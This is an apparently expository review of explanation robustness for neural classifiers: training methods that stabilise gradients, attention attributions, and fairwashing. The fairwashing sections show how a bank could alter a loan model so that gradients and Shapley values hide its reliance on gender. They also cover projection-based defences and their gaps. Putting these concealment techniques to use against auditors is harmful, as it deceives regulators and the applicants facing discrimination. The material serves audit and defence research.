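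The untreated ResNet is also a weak baseline. It reached 77 percent accuracy, while a smaller ResNet-18 that Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi trained from scratch on the same ten classes reached 96.3 percent (*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 2026). Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss to compare networks that fitted the training data equally well. They also kept the standard learning rate low because several of the other methods fail at higher rates. Developers who already use a higher rate may have much of the benefit.

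Results on smaller images were mixed. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 and adversarial training lowered it to 0.18, but the explicit penalty raised it to 0.57 and sharpness-aware minimization raised it to 0.45. For a small transformer on STL-10, which has few labeled images, the large learning rate lowered sensitivity only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65. The researchers note that transformers need more data than this to train reliably. They have not yet tested the method on the full ImageNet dataset or on pretrained transformers.

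### From curvature penalties to learning rates

Earlier researchers tried to reduce curvature directly. In 2020 Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input, which limits how fast the gradient can change. Between the kinks of a ReLU network, this Hessian is

$$H = J^\top \big( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top \big) J$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 rows, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a matrix with only ten rows, one for each class. This makes the penalty affordable, although the formula leaves out the jumps at the kinks.

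On CIFAR-10, the penalty made explanations much harder to manipulate by nearly every measure, and it worked about as well as adversarial training. IG-NORM, which penalizes changes in IG attributions during training, gave the most robust explanations but took much longer to train and reduced accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also found that manipulations aimed at the plain gradient worked on IG. On ImageNet photographs, these manipulations changed the direction of IG maps about as much as those aimed at IG itself, with scores of 0.77 and 0.76. So a manipulator doesn't need to know which of the two explanations a user will look at.

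The formula also shows why the 2026 penalty on steepness works. If training halves $J$ without changing the probabilities, $H$ falls to a quarter of its size but the gradient falls only to half, so the gradient's direction changes half as fast.

A large learning rate reduces curvature without any penalty. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, at a distance $u$ from the lowest point, the loss is roughly $\lambda u^2 / 2$, where $\lambda$ is the valley's curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

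$$u - \eta \lambda u = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, u$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature $\lambda$ is less than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training can therefore settle in valleys with a curvature below 400 at a rate of 0.005, but only below 4 at a rate of 0.5. In narrower valleys, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last until the weights leave the valley.

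This limits curvature with respect to the weights, whereas explanations depend on the inputs. A single unit $f = g(w^\top x)$ shows the connection. Its derivative with respect to the weights is $g'(w^\top x)\,x$ and its derivative with respect to the input is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, so

$$\|\nabla_x f\| = \frac{\|w\|}{\|x\|} \, \|\nabla_w f\|$$

If the output responds weakly to the weights, it also responds weakly to the input, unless the weights are large. Mehrpanah and colleagues use a similar inequality for deep networks, in which a factor $c(x)$ replaces the ratio $\|x\|^2/\|w\|^2$. They assume this factor does not fall as the learning rate rises, and checked this assumption on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits.

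They present the result as a proof that a larger learning rate lowers input curvature on average, but the argument only shows that an upper limit on the curvature falls. They acknowledge that the gap between the actual curvature and this limit shrinks as the learning rate rises, so a network with a lower limit could still have higher curvature. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which also show that too high a rate makes explanations less stable again. The transformer could not train with one large rate for all its layers, so its final classification layer used a rate ten times lower than the rest.

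### Adversarial training with smoothed features

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy in the six-way comparison, but the training there was very mild. When Bhusal and colleagues allowed much larger changes to the training images, accuracy on Imagenette fell from 96.3 to 70.8 percent. The explanations became more concentrated on a few pixels and changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image.

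They also used a score called relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the network's class scores and takes the worst case. Lower is better. By this measure, adversarial training made explanations less stable. To correct this, they added a block near the start of the network that blurs its internal feature maps and adds the result back to the originals. These are the results for the plain gradient:

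| Training | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST ROS | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 96.3% | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 70.8% | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 11.77 | 66.6% | 2.77 |

The ordinary network still has the best ROS on both datasets, although Bhusal and colleagues say that smoothing restores stability. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the plain gradient's ROS only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary network.

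The denominator may explain part of this pattern, because adversarial training aims to keep a network's output steady. Suppose a change to an image alters one network's explanation by 20 percent and its class scores by 2, while a steadier network's explanation changes by 10 percent and its scores by 0.5. The steadier network has the worse ratio, 0.2 against 0.1, even though its explanation changed half as much.

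In a study with 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision, the smoothed networks' maps received the highest ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with smoothing. The cleaner maps thus led the students to put more trust in the less accurate networks, since the ordinary networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets the images came from.

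### Attributions from attention

Users of transformers often explain a model's outputs with attention instead of gradients. In an attention layer, each image patch receives information from the others, and the softmax function turns the patches' relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention-based attribution treats these weights as measures of importance, sometimes after combining them across several layers.

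For these attributions, the most successful treatments in the six-way comparison often increased sensitivity. With attention rollout, which traces the attention weights through all the layers, sensitivity rose from 0.12 (about 7 degrees) in the untreated transformer to 0.30 with the explicit penalty and 0.35 (about 20 degrees) with the large learning rate. When the attention maps of all the layers were averaged, sensitivity rose from 0.03 to 0.11 with the large learning rate. These scores are not directly comparable with those for gradients because the search took more steps here.

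Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this through entropy, which measures how evenly a layer spreads its attention. The attention weights must add up to 1, so if they are forced to be nearly equal, no change to the image can move them far. If a layer can concentrate on one patch, a manipulation may shift its attention to another. Large learning rates produce larger learned weights in the attention layers, which make the attention more concentrated, so manipulation could shift it further. Here too the mathematics gives only an upper limit on the change.

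The untreated transformer's steadiness is not much of an achievement either, because its maps were nearly uniform, and a map with so little information is hard to manipulate. Their average entropy was 5.26, close to the maximum of 5.27, which is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 192 of the image's 196 patches. With the large learning rate, it was equivalent to about 153 patches.

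To test whether normalization was the cause, the researchers replaced softmax with a version of attention whose weights need not add up to 1. The large learning rate then reduced rollout's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17 but raised the sensitivity of a method combining attention with gradients from 0.73 to 1.01. The improvement also depended on using GELU inside the attention layers. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, sharper attention still went with higher sensitivity, so normalization can't be the whole explanation. Developers also can't reuse pretrained weights if they change the attention mechanism.

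### Separating the explainer from the network

An explanation can change because the explanation method is unstable or because the network behaves differently at the new input. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer for Wang and colleagues' accepted 2020 paper asked them to distinguish the robustness of attributions from that of the classifier. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that common scores still fail to separate the two. These scores treat inputs as similar if they look alike or are numerically close, even when the network responds to them very differently.

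Their alternative, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), counts an input $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if the network's raw score $F_y$ for the predicted class $y$ is also close:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde x - x\| \le \rho$$

OSR is the average distance between the attribution of $x$ and the attributions of such inputs, so lower is better. Kiourti and colleagues produce the inputs by training a separate image generator for each image, which takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

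They tested the measure on pairs of networks, one well trained and the other stopped after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 percent. An older sensitivity score, which compares an input's attribution with those of nearby training examples, ranked explanation methods differently for the two networks. By that score, IG came last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the badly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on all three datasets.

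A consistent ranking fits their argument but doesn't prove that OSR measures the right thing, since an alphabetical ranking would be just as consistent. OSR as defined also depends on the scale of the attributions, so dividing all of a method's scores by ten would improve its result tenfold. The limit on output changes is loose too. They set $\delta$ to 5, and a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by 148 if the other classes' scores stay the same. The generator's training loss, as printed, pushes the class score down toward that limit instead of keeping it close to the original.

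Their objection still affects how to read the six-way comparison. Every row of the main table uses the same explanation method, so the differences between rows come from the networks. This is the right comparison for a developer choosing how to train a network, but the scores are misleading when used to choose between explanation methods. On the untreated ResNet, the gradient scored 0.61 and IG 0.10, which makes the gradient look six times as unstable. With the large learning rate, the scores were 0.10 and 0.05, so much of the gradient's apparent disadvantage came from the network.

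The objection also applies to how the search treats the output. Mehrpanah and colleagues set the penalty weight $\gamma$ to 0.0001, so even a change of 10 in the log-probabilities lowers the score by only 0.001. Their search could therefore favor image changes that altered the prediction substantially, in which case a different explanation may be correct. Some of the improvement from 0.61 to 0.10 may reflect steadier predictions, which are valuable but are not the same as resistance to input manipulation. Repeating the search with a firm limit on changes to the log-probabilities would show how much of the improvement remains.

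## A loan model whose gradients can hide its use of gender

Training methods that stabilize a network's gradients do not protect against model manipulation, in which the owner substitutes a model with the same predictions but different gradients. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) worked out how much an owner can change the gradients this way. Fairwashing means making an unfair model look fair, and their simplest example is a bank whose loan model discriminates against women. Their defense keeps only the part of an explanation that the data determine.

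### One set of predictions, many gradients

The bank's model starts with two features. Gender, $x_g$, is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income, $x_i$, runs from 0 to 1. The model is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, $0.9x_g + 0.1x_i$, and converts it into a probability of approval. A man's odds of approval are six times those of a woman with the same income, while moving from the lowest income to the highest raises the odds by only 11 percent. The explanation is the gradient of the sum rather than of the probability, so it consists of the two weights and reveals the discrimination.

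The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant pays. Everyone pays 40 percent, so $x_t = 0.4x_i$, and the quantity $0.4x_i - x_t$ is zero for every applicant. The bank can add any multiple of it to the score:

$$0.9x_g + 0.1x_i + \lambda(0.4x_i - x_t)$$

No prediction changes, but the gradient becomes $(0.9,\; 0.1 + 0.4\lambda,\; -\lambda)$. The data determine the weight on gender and the combined effect of income and tax, but not how the model divides that effect between income and tax.

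| $\lambda$ | Gradient (gender, income, tax) | Gender's share of the total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 90% |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.5, −1) | 38% |
| 10 | (0.9, 4.1, −10) | 6% |
| 1,000 | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) | 0.06% |

Anders and colleagues used a multiple of 1,000. They simulated the applicants because the licenses of the two real credit datasets they had tried did not allow them to publish the results. After they rescaled the scores to add up to 1, the altered model seemed to rely only on financial information.

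The weight on gender is still 0.9, but the other two weights are far larger. The same is true of the gradient × input scores, which for a man with an income of 0.5 change from 0.9, 0.05 and 0 to 0.9, 200.05 and −200. They still add up to 0.95, so checking the total would not expose the change. A reader might notice that the two huge scores almost cancel and add them to recover the original 0.05. Adding scores wouldn't help if the bank also recorded each applicant's title, Mr. or Ms., as 1 or −1. The bank could then move the whole 0.9 from gender to title, and the gradient for gender would be zero.

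Real tax bills aren't a fixed percentage of income, which limits how far the bank can manipulate the gradients without noticeably changing the scores. If an applicant's tax differs from 40 percent of income by 0.001 on the model's scale, adding 1,000 times that difference changes the score by 1, which an accuracy test would probably detect. Adding 10 times the difference changes the score by only 0.01 and still cuts gender's share to 6 percent.

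SmoothGrad made input manipulation harder, but it has no effect here because the altered model is linear. The gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the applicant, so averaging the gradients doesn't change the explanation.

### Why the data leave most slopes free

The same is true of images, although their pixels depend on each other in more complicated ways than income and tax do. If realistic images lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold in a space of $D$ pixel values, training and testing only show how the output changes from one realistic image to another, not how it changes in the other $D - d$ directions, which are the large majority.

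Anders and colleagues prove that this freedom is enough to produce nearly any explanation. They assume that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold and that the model's partial derivatives are bounded. They then take any target explanation $h$, which may vary from input to input, and scale the gradient and the target so that every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Under these conditions, there is another model $\tilde f$ that gives exactly the same output as $f$ at every point of the manifold, with a gradient that satisfies

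$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( \frac{\partial \tilde f(x)}{\partial x_i} - h_i(x) \right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

The proof generalizes the bank's trick. Near any data point, it uses $d$ coordinates that run along the manifold and $D - d$ that measure displacement from it. The latter are zero on the data, so adding any multiple of them to the model changes its slopes there but not its outputs. This lets $D - d$ of the slopes match the target exactly. The remaining $d$ can each differ from the target by at most 1, and dividing by $D$ gives the bound. A standard technique then joins these local constructions into one smooth function.

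Anders and colleagues used a 30-dimensional manifold for the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, which have 784 pixels, so the bound is about 0.04. For the loan model, the bound is two thirds, which is no real constraint. The bank can hide the model's use of gender because one free direction is enough to make the weight on gender look small by comparison.

The bound applies to scores measured along and across the manifold, but it can fail for pixel scores. Suppose all realistic images lie on a line along which every pixel brightens equally. If the model's slope is 0.5 for every pixel and the target is −0.5 for every pixel, the gap between them points along the line, where the data fix the slope. No altered model can reduce this gap, so the mean squared gap stays at 1 instead of falling to $1/D$. Most target pictures have only a small component along the manifold, so this exception rarely helps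 a defender.

Anders and colleagues also prove the result for gradient × input and for one version of LRP. They don't prove it for IG, but they manipulate IG explanations in their experiments.

### Projecting the explanation onto the data

The directions in which an input can move slightly while staying on the manifold make up the tangent space at that input. For a point on the surface of a ball, it is the flat plane that touches the ball there. Any gradient splits into one part inside the tangent space and another at right angles to it. Projection keeps the first part and discards the second. If the perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$ span the tangent space, the projected gradient is

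$$P \, \nabla f(x), \qquad P = \sum_{j=1}^{d} q_j \, q_j^\top$$

Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold have the same slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical.

For the loan model, Anders and colleagues treat the plane $x_t = 0.4x_i$ as the data manifold. One direction in this plane is gender. The other is $(0, 1, 0.4)/\sqrt{1.16}$, in which income and tax rise together. The slope in that second direction is

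$$\frac{(0.1 + 0.4\lambda) - 0.4\lambda}{\sqrt{1.16}} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1.16}} \approx 0.093$$

The multiple $\lambda$ cancels, so the projected gradient is $(0.9, 0.0862, 0.0345)$ for every model in the table, and gender is again clearly the most important feature.

The projected weights also have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that give the same predictions. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, keeps a linear model's weights within the span of its training data. An honest lender that applied a little weight decay would therefore end up close to the projected weights without trying to.

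Projection gives tax a score of 0.0345 even for the original model, which ignores tax. The split between income and tax also depends on their units. If tax were $k$ times income, income would receive $0.1/(1+k^2)$ and tax would receive $0.1k/(1+k^2)$. Anders and colleagues rescaled income to run from 0 to 1 but left tax at 0.4 times income. If they had also rescaled tax to run from 0 to 1, each feature would have received 0.05. The problem is less serious for images because pixels share a unit. For a loan model, the choice of units is arbitrary and could change which reasons a declined applicant receives.

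### Finding the tangent space

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of realistic photographs, so Anders and colleagues estimate the tangent space in one of two ways.

When there are enough similar images, they take an image's nearest neighbors in the training set and fit the flat $d$-dimensional surface that passes closest to all of them. This works only if the neighbors are slight variations of the image, as in handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. They chose $d = 30$ by checking how well the images could be rebuilt from the surfaces.

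The nearest neighbors of a CIFAR-10 photograph are often pictures of something else with similar colors, so Anders and colleagues use an autoencoder for this dataset. An encoder network compresses each image into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from it. Small changes to the code should produce realistic changes to the image, so the derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the code point along the manifold. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, finds the $d$ directions in which the image changes most. The method took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Anders and colleagues say that the same step is challenging for ImageNet and takes a lot of computation.

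Their proof that this recovers the true tangent space covers only an autoencoder that reproduces every image perfectly, and they acknowledge having no proof for real autoencoders. An imperfect estimate could weaken security, because some of the directions the owner can freely change may survive the projection.

IG needs a further approximation. In principle, each gradient on the path needs its own projection, but points on a straight line from a black image to a photograph generally don't lie on the manifold. Anders and colleagues use the projection at the photograph for the whole path, which they found to be more robust, so the guarantee for IG holds only in special cases, such as a linear model on flat data.

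### Maps that show the number 42

Anders and colleagues tested the theory on images by training altered networks to reproduce the original network's outputs while producing explanation maps that showed the number 42. They used a small convolutional network for the digits and clothing and VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The new maps scored about 0.8 against the target on a structural similarity index where 1 means identical, even for test images not used in training. A single altered network could mislead users of the gradient, gradient × input and IG.

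This table gives the accuracy of the original networks and of those altered to mislead each explanation method:

| Network | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
| Altered for the gradient | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Altered for gradient × input | 98.96% | 94.48% | 91.53% |
| Altered for IG | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |
| Altered for LRP | 98.95% | 94.68% | 92.08% |

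Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 percent. That fits the first two datasets, but the CIFAR-10 networks lost between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points. An auditor might notice such a loss, but only with the original network for comparison.

After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked very similar, and the 42 was gone. The projected maps were also less grainy. Anders and colleagues expected this, because training leaves the discarded components more or less random.

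An owner who knows about the defense can try to manipulate the projected explanation instead. Anders and colleagues tested this fairly, using the same projection for the manipulation as for the defense. The projected maps resembled the target far less than the unprojected ones had, even when the researchers put more weight on matching it. However, they tested only small images, and they claim only that projected explanations are considerably more robust.

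In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues also altered trained models to hide their use of a sensitive feature from many explanation methods, with little change in accuracy. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still lists this vulnerability among the most significant findings in its field. Shapley values are also vulnerable and have a corresponding repair.

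### Three gaps in the guarantee

The guarantee requires the two models to agree exactly on the whole manifold, but a test can only show that they nearly agree at the points tested. Suppose we add $0.001\sin(1000t)$ to the loan score, where $t$ is income and tax is 40 percent of income. The probability of approval changes by at most 0.00025, too little to notice, but the slope of the added term is $\cos(1000t)$, which can be as large as 1, ten times the model's original weight on income. After projection, the score for income can lie anywhere between −0.78 and 0.95, depending on the applicant's exact income. For some applicants, income now outranks gender. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses a similar small, fast sine wave to show that two models with nearly equal losses can have very different gradients.

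A limit on curvature closes this gap. Let $u(t)$ be the difference between two models along the manifold, and suppose that it never exceeds $\epsilon$ in size and that its second derivative never exceeds $M$. Comparing $u$ at $t - s$ and $t + s$ shows that its slope at $t$ is at most $\epsilon/s + Ms/2$. The best choice of $s$ gives

$$|u'(t)| \le \sqrt{2 \epsilon M}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 1$, the slopes can differ by only 0.045. This limit doesn't apply to the sine wave, because its second derivative reaches 1,000. Projection thus protects against changes off the data, but it protects against rapid ripples along the data only if the model is smooth. An auditor can't assume the model is smooth when its owner trained it.

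Gender in the loan example is a yes/no feature, coded as 1 or −1. If the bank replaces $0.9x_g$ with $0.9\sin(\pi x_g/2)$, every applicant gets the same prediction as before, because the two expressions are equal at both values. But the sine curve is flat at both values, so the gradient for gender is zero, and it stays zero after projection onto the plane.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The real applicants lie on two line segments, one for each gender, so gender is constant along each. The tangent space therefore contains only the direction in which income and tax rise together, and a strict projection would remove gender even from the honest model's explanation. Anders and colleagues avoid this by treating the data as a full plane, which is safe only if the auditor knows that the model is linear in gender. IG does better here because, when it compares a man with a woman who has the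 same finances, completeness requires it to attribute the full difference of 1.8 to gender under either model.

Adding the same number to all of an image classifier's raw class scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, and the number can vary from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a model's owner can use this to change the gradient of a raw score arbitrarily, including in directions along the manifold. Anders and colleagues compute their explanations from raw scores, and their guarantee holds because they require the raw scores to match. An auditor who checks only the probabilities could find that two networks agree on every possible image even though their projected gradients differ.

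*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG-19, a standard image network, using Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients. A slight change to the network badly distorted the Grad-CAM maps computed from raw scores but left all the final outputs and the maps computed from probabilities unchanged. Auditors can therefore avoid this vulnerability by differentiating the probabilities or their logarithms.

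### What projection throws away

A slope in a direction the data never takes still describes how the model would behave if an input moved that way. Suppose the government raises the tax rate to 41 percent, so that a man with an income of 0.5 pays 0.205 instead of 0.2. The original model ignores tax and, assuming it has no constant term, still gives him a 72 percent chance of approval. The altered model with a multiple of 1,000 lowers his score by 5, which reduces his chance to 2 percent. Its plain gradient clearly shows this sensitivity as a weight of −1,000 on tax, but the projected gradient is the same for both models.

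A regulator reviewing last year's decisions can ignore directions in which no applicant varied. But an engineer deciding whether the model can stay in use after a change in tax law needs the gradient's components in those directions, which projection discards, because future applicants may vary along them.

For image networks, the part of the gradient that lies off the data manifold is usually large. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the length of the projected gradient as a fraction of the length of the whole gradient. To know the manifold exactly, they trained a classifier on digits that an autoencoder had generated from codes of ten numbers. Each image had 1,024 pixels, so the fraction for a random vector would be about $\sqrt{10/1024}$, or 0.1. The gradient's average was 0.31, which is well above chance but still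 leaves about nine tenths of its squared length off the manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) similarly reports that gradients of the loss frequently point away from the data manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with little or no robust training responded more strongly to random changes off the manifold than to equally large changes along it. Projection hides this weakness from anyone who wants to know how a network might fail on unusual or deliberately altered images.

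### Is alignment with the data a sign of a good explanation?

Bordt and colleagues argue that projection has a second benefit, because the part of an explanation inside the tangent space is the part that people can interpret. They tested this by showing people pairs of images without mentioning explanations:

| Question | First option (fraction in tangent space) | Second option (fraction in tangent space) | Times chosen |
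|---|---|---|---|
| Which better highlights the object? (CIFAR-10) | Gradient (0.27) | Gradient × input (0.43) | 36 and 217 |
| Which is more structured? (MNIST) | Part off the manifold (0) | Part in the tangent space (1) | 0 and 580 |
| Which is more structured? (MNIST) | Less aligned attribution (0.32) | More aligned attribution (0.38) | 143 and 315 |

The preferences are clear, but they concern how the maps look, and a map can look structured without having anything to do with the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent space is perfectly aligned and often looks like part of a digit, even though it doesn't depend on what the classifier learned. They conclude that alignment is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

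Bordt and colleagues hold that a component with no meaningful relation to the data doesn't explain anything, even if the model responds strongly to it. The tax example counts against this, because the weight of −1,000 lies off the data and is still the most important fact about how the altered model would behave under a new tax law.

High accuracy doesn't ensure alignment either. Bordt and colleagues construct a problem on which a network classifies every test case correctly, yet its gradient lies entirely off the manifold for almost half of them, so a projected explanation of those cases would be blank. During ordinary training on the generated digits, alignment rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

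Adversarial training avoided this decline and raised the average fraction from 0.31 to 0.68. Srinivas and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They prove that, for very small noise, a gradient lies close to the tangent space exactly when the model is much less sensitive to noise off the manifold than to noise in general. A penalty on steepness discourages slopes in every direction, but only the slopes along the manifold help the model fit its training data, so the others shrink first. They saw this pattern in their CIFAR-10 networks, where stronger training first reduced sensitivity off the manifold and left sensitivity along it about the same. Even stronger training reduced sensitivity along the manifold too, and accuracy dropped steeply. An honest developer can therefore get much of the benefit of projection without estimating a manifold, but a bank that wants to hide something won't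 train its model this way.

Recent work has more often found other uses for the manifold idea than attacked the projection again. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, choose the baseline for IG so that the attribution lies close to the tangent space. The query-based method FreeMCG also suppresses directions off the manifold.

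Other researchers have curved IG's path so that it passes through realistic images. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared curved paths from image generators with straight lines between the same endpoints, on three datasets and two classifiers. The straight lines did as well or significantly better. Averaging IG over several random-noise baselines, without a generator, ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. The networks had not been manipulated, so the results don't show whether projection resists manipulation, but they do weaken the case for using a compute-heavy model of the manifold when nobody suspects manipulation.

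### Explaining a retrained copy

In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) tested more explanation methods on altered models and proposed an alternative to projection. They trained image classifiers whose gradients highlighted an uninformative patch in the top left corner, with no loss of accuracy. Although the training targeted only the plain gradient, it also ruined the maps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

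To score the explanations, they used images in which they knew which pixels mattered. One set showed handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with smaller digits and noise as distractions. The other was chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise added to every healthy case. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia cases, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 0, which confirmed that the classifier relied on the patch alone. If the important region had $n$ pixels, they compared it with the $n$ highest-scoring pixels and divided the size of the overlap by the size of the two regions combined, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

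| Method | Digits, original | Digits, altered | X-rays, original | X-rays, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

The digits are better evidence than the X-rays about SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, because both methods failed on the X-rays before anyone altered the classifier. FullGrad, which also uses gradients inside the network, held up well on the digits but failed badly on the X-rays.

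Bhalla and colleagues propose an alternative called DiET, short for distractor erasure tuning. It starts with a copy of the classifier and alternates between two steps. The first finds the smallest set of pixels that preserves the copy's output when a plain color replaces all the others. The second retrains the copy so that erasing those other pixels affects it even less, while keeping its predictions close to the original's. The final set of pixels is the explanation. DiET never uses the gradient at the original image to measure importance, which helps explain why the corner patch hardly affected the digit results.

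DiET requires full access to the model and its training data, which a bank under suspicion may not willingly provide. Bhalla and colleagues found that, on the digits, 1,500 unlabeled images worked nearly as well as the full training set, so an auditor might be able to collect enough data independently.

As with β-smoothing, though, the explanation describes a different network from the one in use. Bhalla and colleagues support the substitution by showing that the copies of the altered networks gave the same label as the originals on 97 to 100 percent of images. But a fairwashed model can also match the original's labels, since two models can agree on the data and still depend on different features. The planted signals are better evidence because they show that the copy identified the pixels the original relied on, but an auditor of a real loan model would have no planted signal to check.

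## Shapley values when a model is changed outside its data

LIME and Shapley values don't use gradients, but the bank's altered loan model distorts the usual Shapley values as badly as it distorts gradients. KernelSHAP, for example, replaces an absent feature with values from a background dataset, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explains. It therefore runs the model on mixtures, such as one applicant's income with another's tax bill. Most of these mixtures break the rule that tax is 40 percent of income, so the bank can change the model's outputs for them without changing any real decision.

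For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose half of all applicants are men, the average income is 0.5, and the applicant is a man with an income of 0.7. In the original model, the Shapley values are 0.9 for gender, 0.02 for income and 0 for tax. In the version with the multiple of 1,000, they are 0.9, 80.02 and −80, so gender again looks negligible.

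LIME also changes features without regard to how they depend on each other. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can rely on race in its decisions about real people while LIME and SHAP present other features as the main reason.

### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

Shapley values can fill in the features outside $S$, written $\bar S$, in several ways, each with its own value function $v(S)$. Let $x$ be the case to explain and $X$ a random case from the data. The marginal value function keeps $x_S$ and draws the other features from the data as a whole:

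$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \big]$$

The conditional value function averages only over cases that share the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \big]$$

Taufiq and colleagues proposed a third option, ManifoldShap. It fills in features as the marginal version does, but ignores every mixture that falls outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs:

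$$v_Z(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \, \mathbb{1}\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\} \big]}{\mathbb{P}\big( (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z \big)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for mixtures inside $Z$ and 0 for the rest. Dividing by the probability that a mixture is inside $Z$ turns the remaining sum back into an average.

Their general definition is interventional, meaning it draws the absent features from the distribution that would result from setting the known features to $x_S$. Raising a person's real income would also raise their tax, but entering a higher income into the model would not change the tax input. If "setting" a feature means changing only the model's input, the interventional and marginal versions are the same.

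Researchers disagree about which version is the default. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call the conditional version standard. But *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software packages rely on the marginal one, so most people who run SHAP get values that can be distorted by changing the model outside its data.

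### An applicant who cannot exist

Suppose a lender's model gives one point for having a mortgage and ignores whether the applicant owns a home. Among applicants, 40 percent own a home with a mortgage, 20 percent own one outright and 40 percent have neither a home nor a mortgage. An altered model gives every applicant the same score as before, but gives −2 to the impossible combination of a mortgage and no home.

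Consider an applicant with both a home and a mortgage. When only the mortgage is known, the marginal version fills in home ownership from the whole population, so 40 percent of its mixtures are impossible. The original model gives $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1$, and the altered one gives $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.2$. The other three values are the same for both models: 0.4 when nothing is known, 0.4 when only home ownership is known, and 1 when both are known. The mortgage's Shapley value therefore falls from

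$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.4) + (1 - 0.4)\big] = 0.6 \quad \text{to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-0.2 - 0.4) + (1 - 0.4)\big] = 0$$

and home ownership, which affects no real applicant's score, rises from 0 to 0.6.

If $Z$ contains the three real combinations, ManifoldShap drops the impossible mixtures and gives $(0.6 \times 1)/0.6 = 1$ for both models. The table also covers an applicant with neither a home nor a mortgage. Each cell lists the mortgage score, then the home ownership score.

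| Value function | Model | Home and mortgage | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Original | 0.6, 0 | −0.4, 0 |
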